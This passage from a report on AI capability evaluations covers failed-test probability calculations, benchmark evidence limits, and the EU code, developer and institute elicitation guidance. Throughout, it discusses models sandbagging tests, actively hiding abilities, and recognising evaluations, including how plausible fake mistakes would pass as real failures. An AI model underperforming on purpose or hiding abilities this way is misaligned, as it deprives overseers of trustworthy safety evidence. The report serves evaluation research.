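|---|---|---|
| One test that misses 10% | 10% | 2.4% |
| One test that misses 65% | 65% | 14% |
| Two tests that miss 10% each, independently | 1% | 0.25% |
| Two tests that miss the same 10% | 10% | 2.4% |
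| Two tests, the second missing half of what the first missed | 5% | 1.2% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 2.4%. A second test can reduce this figure about tenfold, or not at all if it fails in the same cases as the first. Two similar steering methods may both fail on a model that keeps suppressing the behavior again, so combining steering with training is usually better than trying a second steering vector.

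An average miss rate can also obscure the worst case. Suppose the 20% consists of a 15% chance that the model has an ability it is not hiding and a 5% chance that it is actively hiding one. If the method misses 5% of the first kind and 80% of the second, a failed test lowers the total chance to 5.6%, but active hiding makes up about 84% of that. The chance of active hiding has only fallen from 5% to about 4.7%, so the result is much less reassuring about deception than it is overall.

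The formula also treats the whole evaluation as one test, while a benchmark consists of many prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on n prompts should change the odds between a higher harm rate p₁ and a lower one p₀:

new odds = old odds × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses and the possible rates of harm are 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher rate shrink to about 7% of their former value. A 20% chance of the higher rate falls to 1.8%. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds shrink only to 77% of their former value, and the 20% chance falls to 16%. A clean benchmark can thus be strong evidence about common harms but weak evidence about rare ones.

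A better method can provide more evidence than a larger benchmark. Kaur describes an attack that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure of this attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both kinds of model provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone does not make a test informative.

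### Matching the claim to the evidence

"The model cannot do this" is too vague for a safety case. The table lists four more specific claims.

| Claim: the model cannot do it... | Evidence required | Whom the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Under ordinary prompts | Many samples from realistic use | Users who are not trying to elicit the ability |
| Under any prompt found | A documented search that includes tools, worked examples and repeated attempts | Text-only users no more skilled or persistent than the testers |
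| With activation access | Several steering methods that have worked on models with known hidden abilities, as well as the prompt search | People who can steer the model but not train it |
| After a stated amount of fine-tuning | Scores at increasing amounts of data and compute, with the best available examples and settings | People with the weights, or a fine-tuning service, and no more resources or skill than stated |

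None of these claims automatically covers techniques invented later. They also concern what people can do with the model. To show that a model will not use a hidden ability on its own, an evaluator also has to argue that the model did not sandbag the tests and that nothing in deployment will trigger the ability.

If only steering elicits a behavior, that does not prove that text-only users can elicit it. Almost surely no prompt reproduces the steered activation exactly, and the steering vector may act through a dormant pathway. To show a risk from text-only users, an evaluator would have to find a prompt that also elicits the behavior.

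The success with steering is still direct evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do, as long as the vector did not supply the ability itself. It also gives testers a reason to keep searching for a prompt that works and to distrust the model's earlier low score.

### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), contains the most detailed requirements on elicitation. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Developers may show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

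Developers who sign the code commit to elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. They must minimize the risk of under-elicitation and of deception during tests, such as sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do and how people are likely to use the model, including its tools. The code mentions fine-tuning and prompt engineering as possible methods.

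These requirements fit the evidence on misuse well, because they direct testers to compare themselves with particular attackers. They are vaguer about sandbagging, because the two minimum standards concern attackers and expected use, and neither specifies how well a method must work against a model that sandbags. The section on elicitation lists fine-tuning only as an example and does not mention activation steering.

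The code does provide for deeper access, under which evaluation teams should receive activations, raw model outputs, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". Independent outside evaluators should also get adequate access, but developers may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe or if no qualified evaluators can be found.

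The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. That is about 160 hours for one person. The blue team had the same amount of time in the first phase of the UK auditing game, and it classified only one of five models correctly. The comparison is rough, because a real evaluation may involve several people and a single model, but 20 days could easily be too short.

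Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model, read its activations and, where the developer uses steering to suppress evaluation awareness, steer it in an equivalent way. It also argues that they should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show this is unnecessary. Apollo performs such evaluations and would benefit from these rules, but the proposal is reasonable because a tester who sees only the model's text cannot check a developer's claims about steering.

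### What developers and institutes do

In their safety frameworks, developers set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Barnett and Thiergart say that Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks depend on the assumption that a model is probably safe to release if testers cannot get it to do the test tasks. They argue that developers should have to publish and justify such assumptions, and that regulators should be able to halt development if the justification is inadequate. This rule would be hard to meet for risks from autonomous models, because they think it is unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers had elicited everything such a model can do. Redwood Research is more lenient in the short term and accepts simplifying assumptions if developers state them clearly and have good reasons for them.

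Developers' tests do not always support the strongest claim in the table. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss provided evidence about attackers who have the weights, while Anthropic relied on prompting to test Mythos Preview's covert abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported methods with the European code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the methods included flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and up to five attempts per problem in some tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Both methods help reveal rare successes, but a model could sandbag all five attempts.

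METR (2025) also offers an example framework that companies can adapt, with sections on qualified testers, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations. Its earlier guidelines say more about how to handle a failed test. They divide failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures, such as refusals and software bugs, which testers should fix or count as successes.
- Tradeoffs, where a simple correction helps on one task but may hurt on others.
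- Real failures, such as faulty technical reasoning, which have no obvious remedy.

Testers try to fix real failures on practice tasks but let the remaining ones count on the final test. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability. But if a sandbagging model made plausible technical mistakes, they would look like real failures. METR suggests checking the procedure on a password-locked model, which would reveal some of this weakness. It describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses that it has not tested experimentally.

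Government institutes concentrate on prompts and tools. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol lists prompting, external tools, choosing among several answers, and systems in which multiple copies of a model criticize one another. The institute also asks testers to consider the skills and computing power of different attackers. The protocol does not list fine-tuning, although the institute later found in its own auditing game that fine-tuning was the most effective technique against sandbagging.

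NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to develop their prompts on one set of problems and report results on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 problems for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. Otherwise, evaluators could overestimate a model by tailoring the prompt to the test. They should follow the same rule when choosing a steering vector's layer and strength.

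The network also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. But its elicitation advice mainly covers prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort and scoring, and excludes the interpretation of results. Evaluators who follow it carefully can support a claim about the prompts they found, but they need different experiments to extend that claim to activation access or fine-tuning.

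The European code's section on elicitation and both institutes' guidance also set no limit on how often a method may miss hidden abilities in models known to have them. In the illustrative calculation, a failed test left a 2.4% chance of a hidden ability with one method and 14% with another, so a regulator who learns only that the model failed cannot tell which figure is closer to the true chance.
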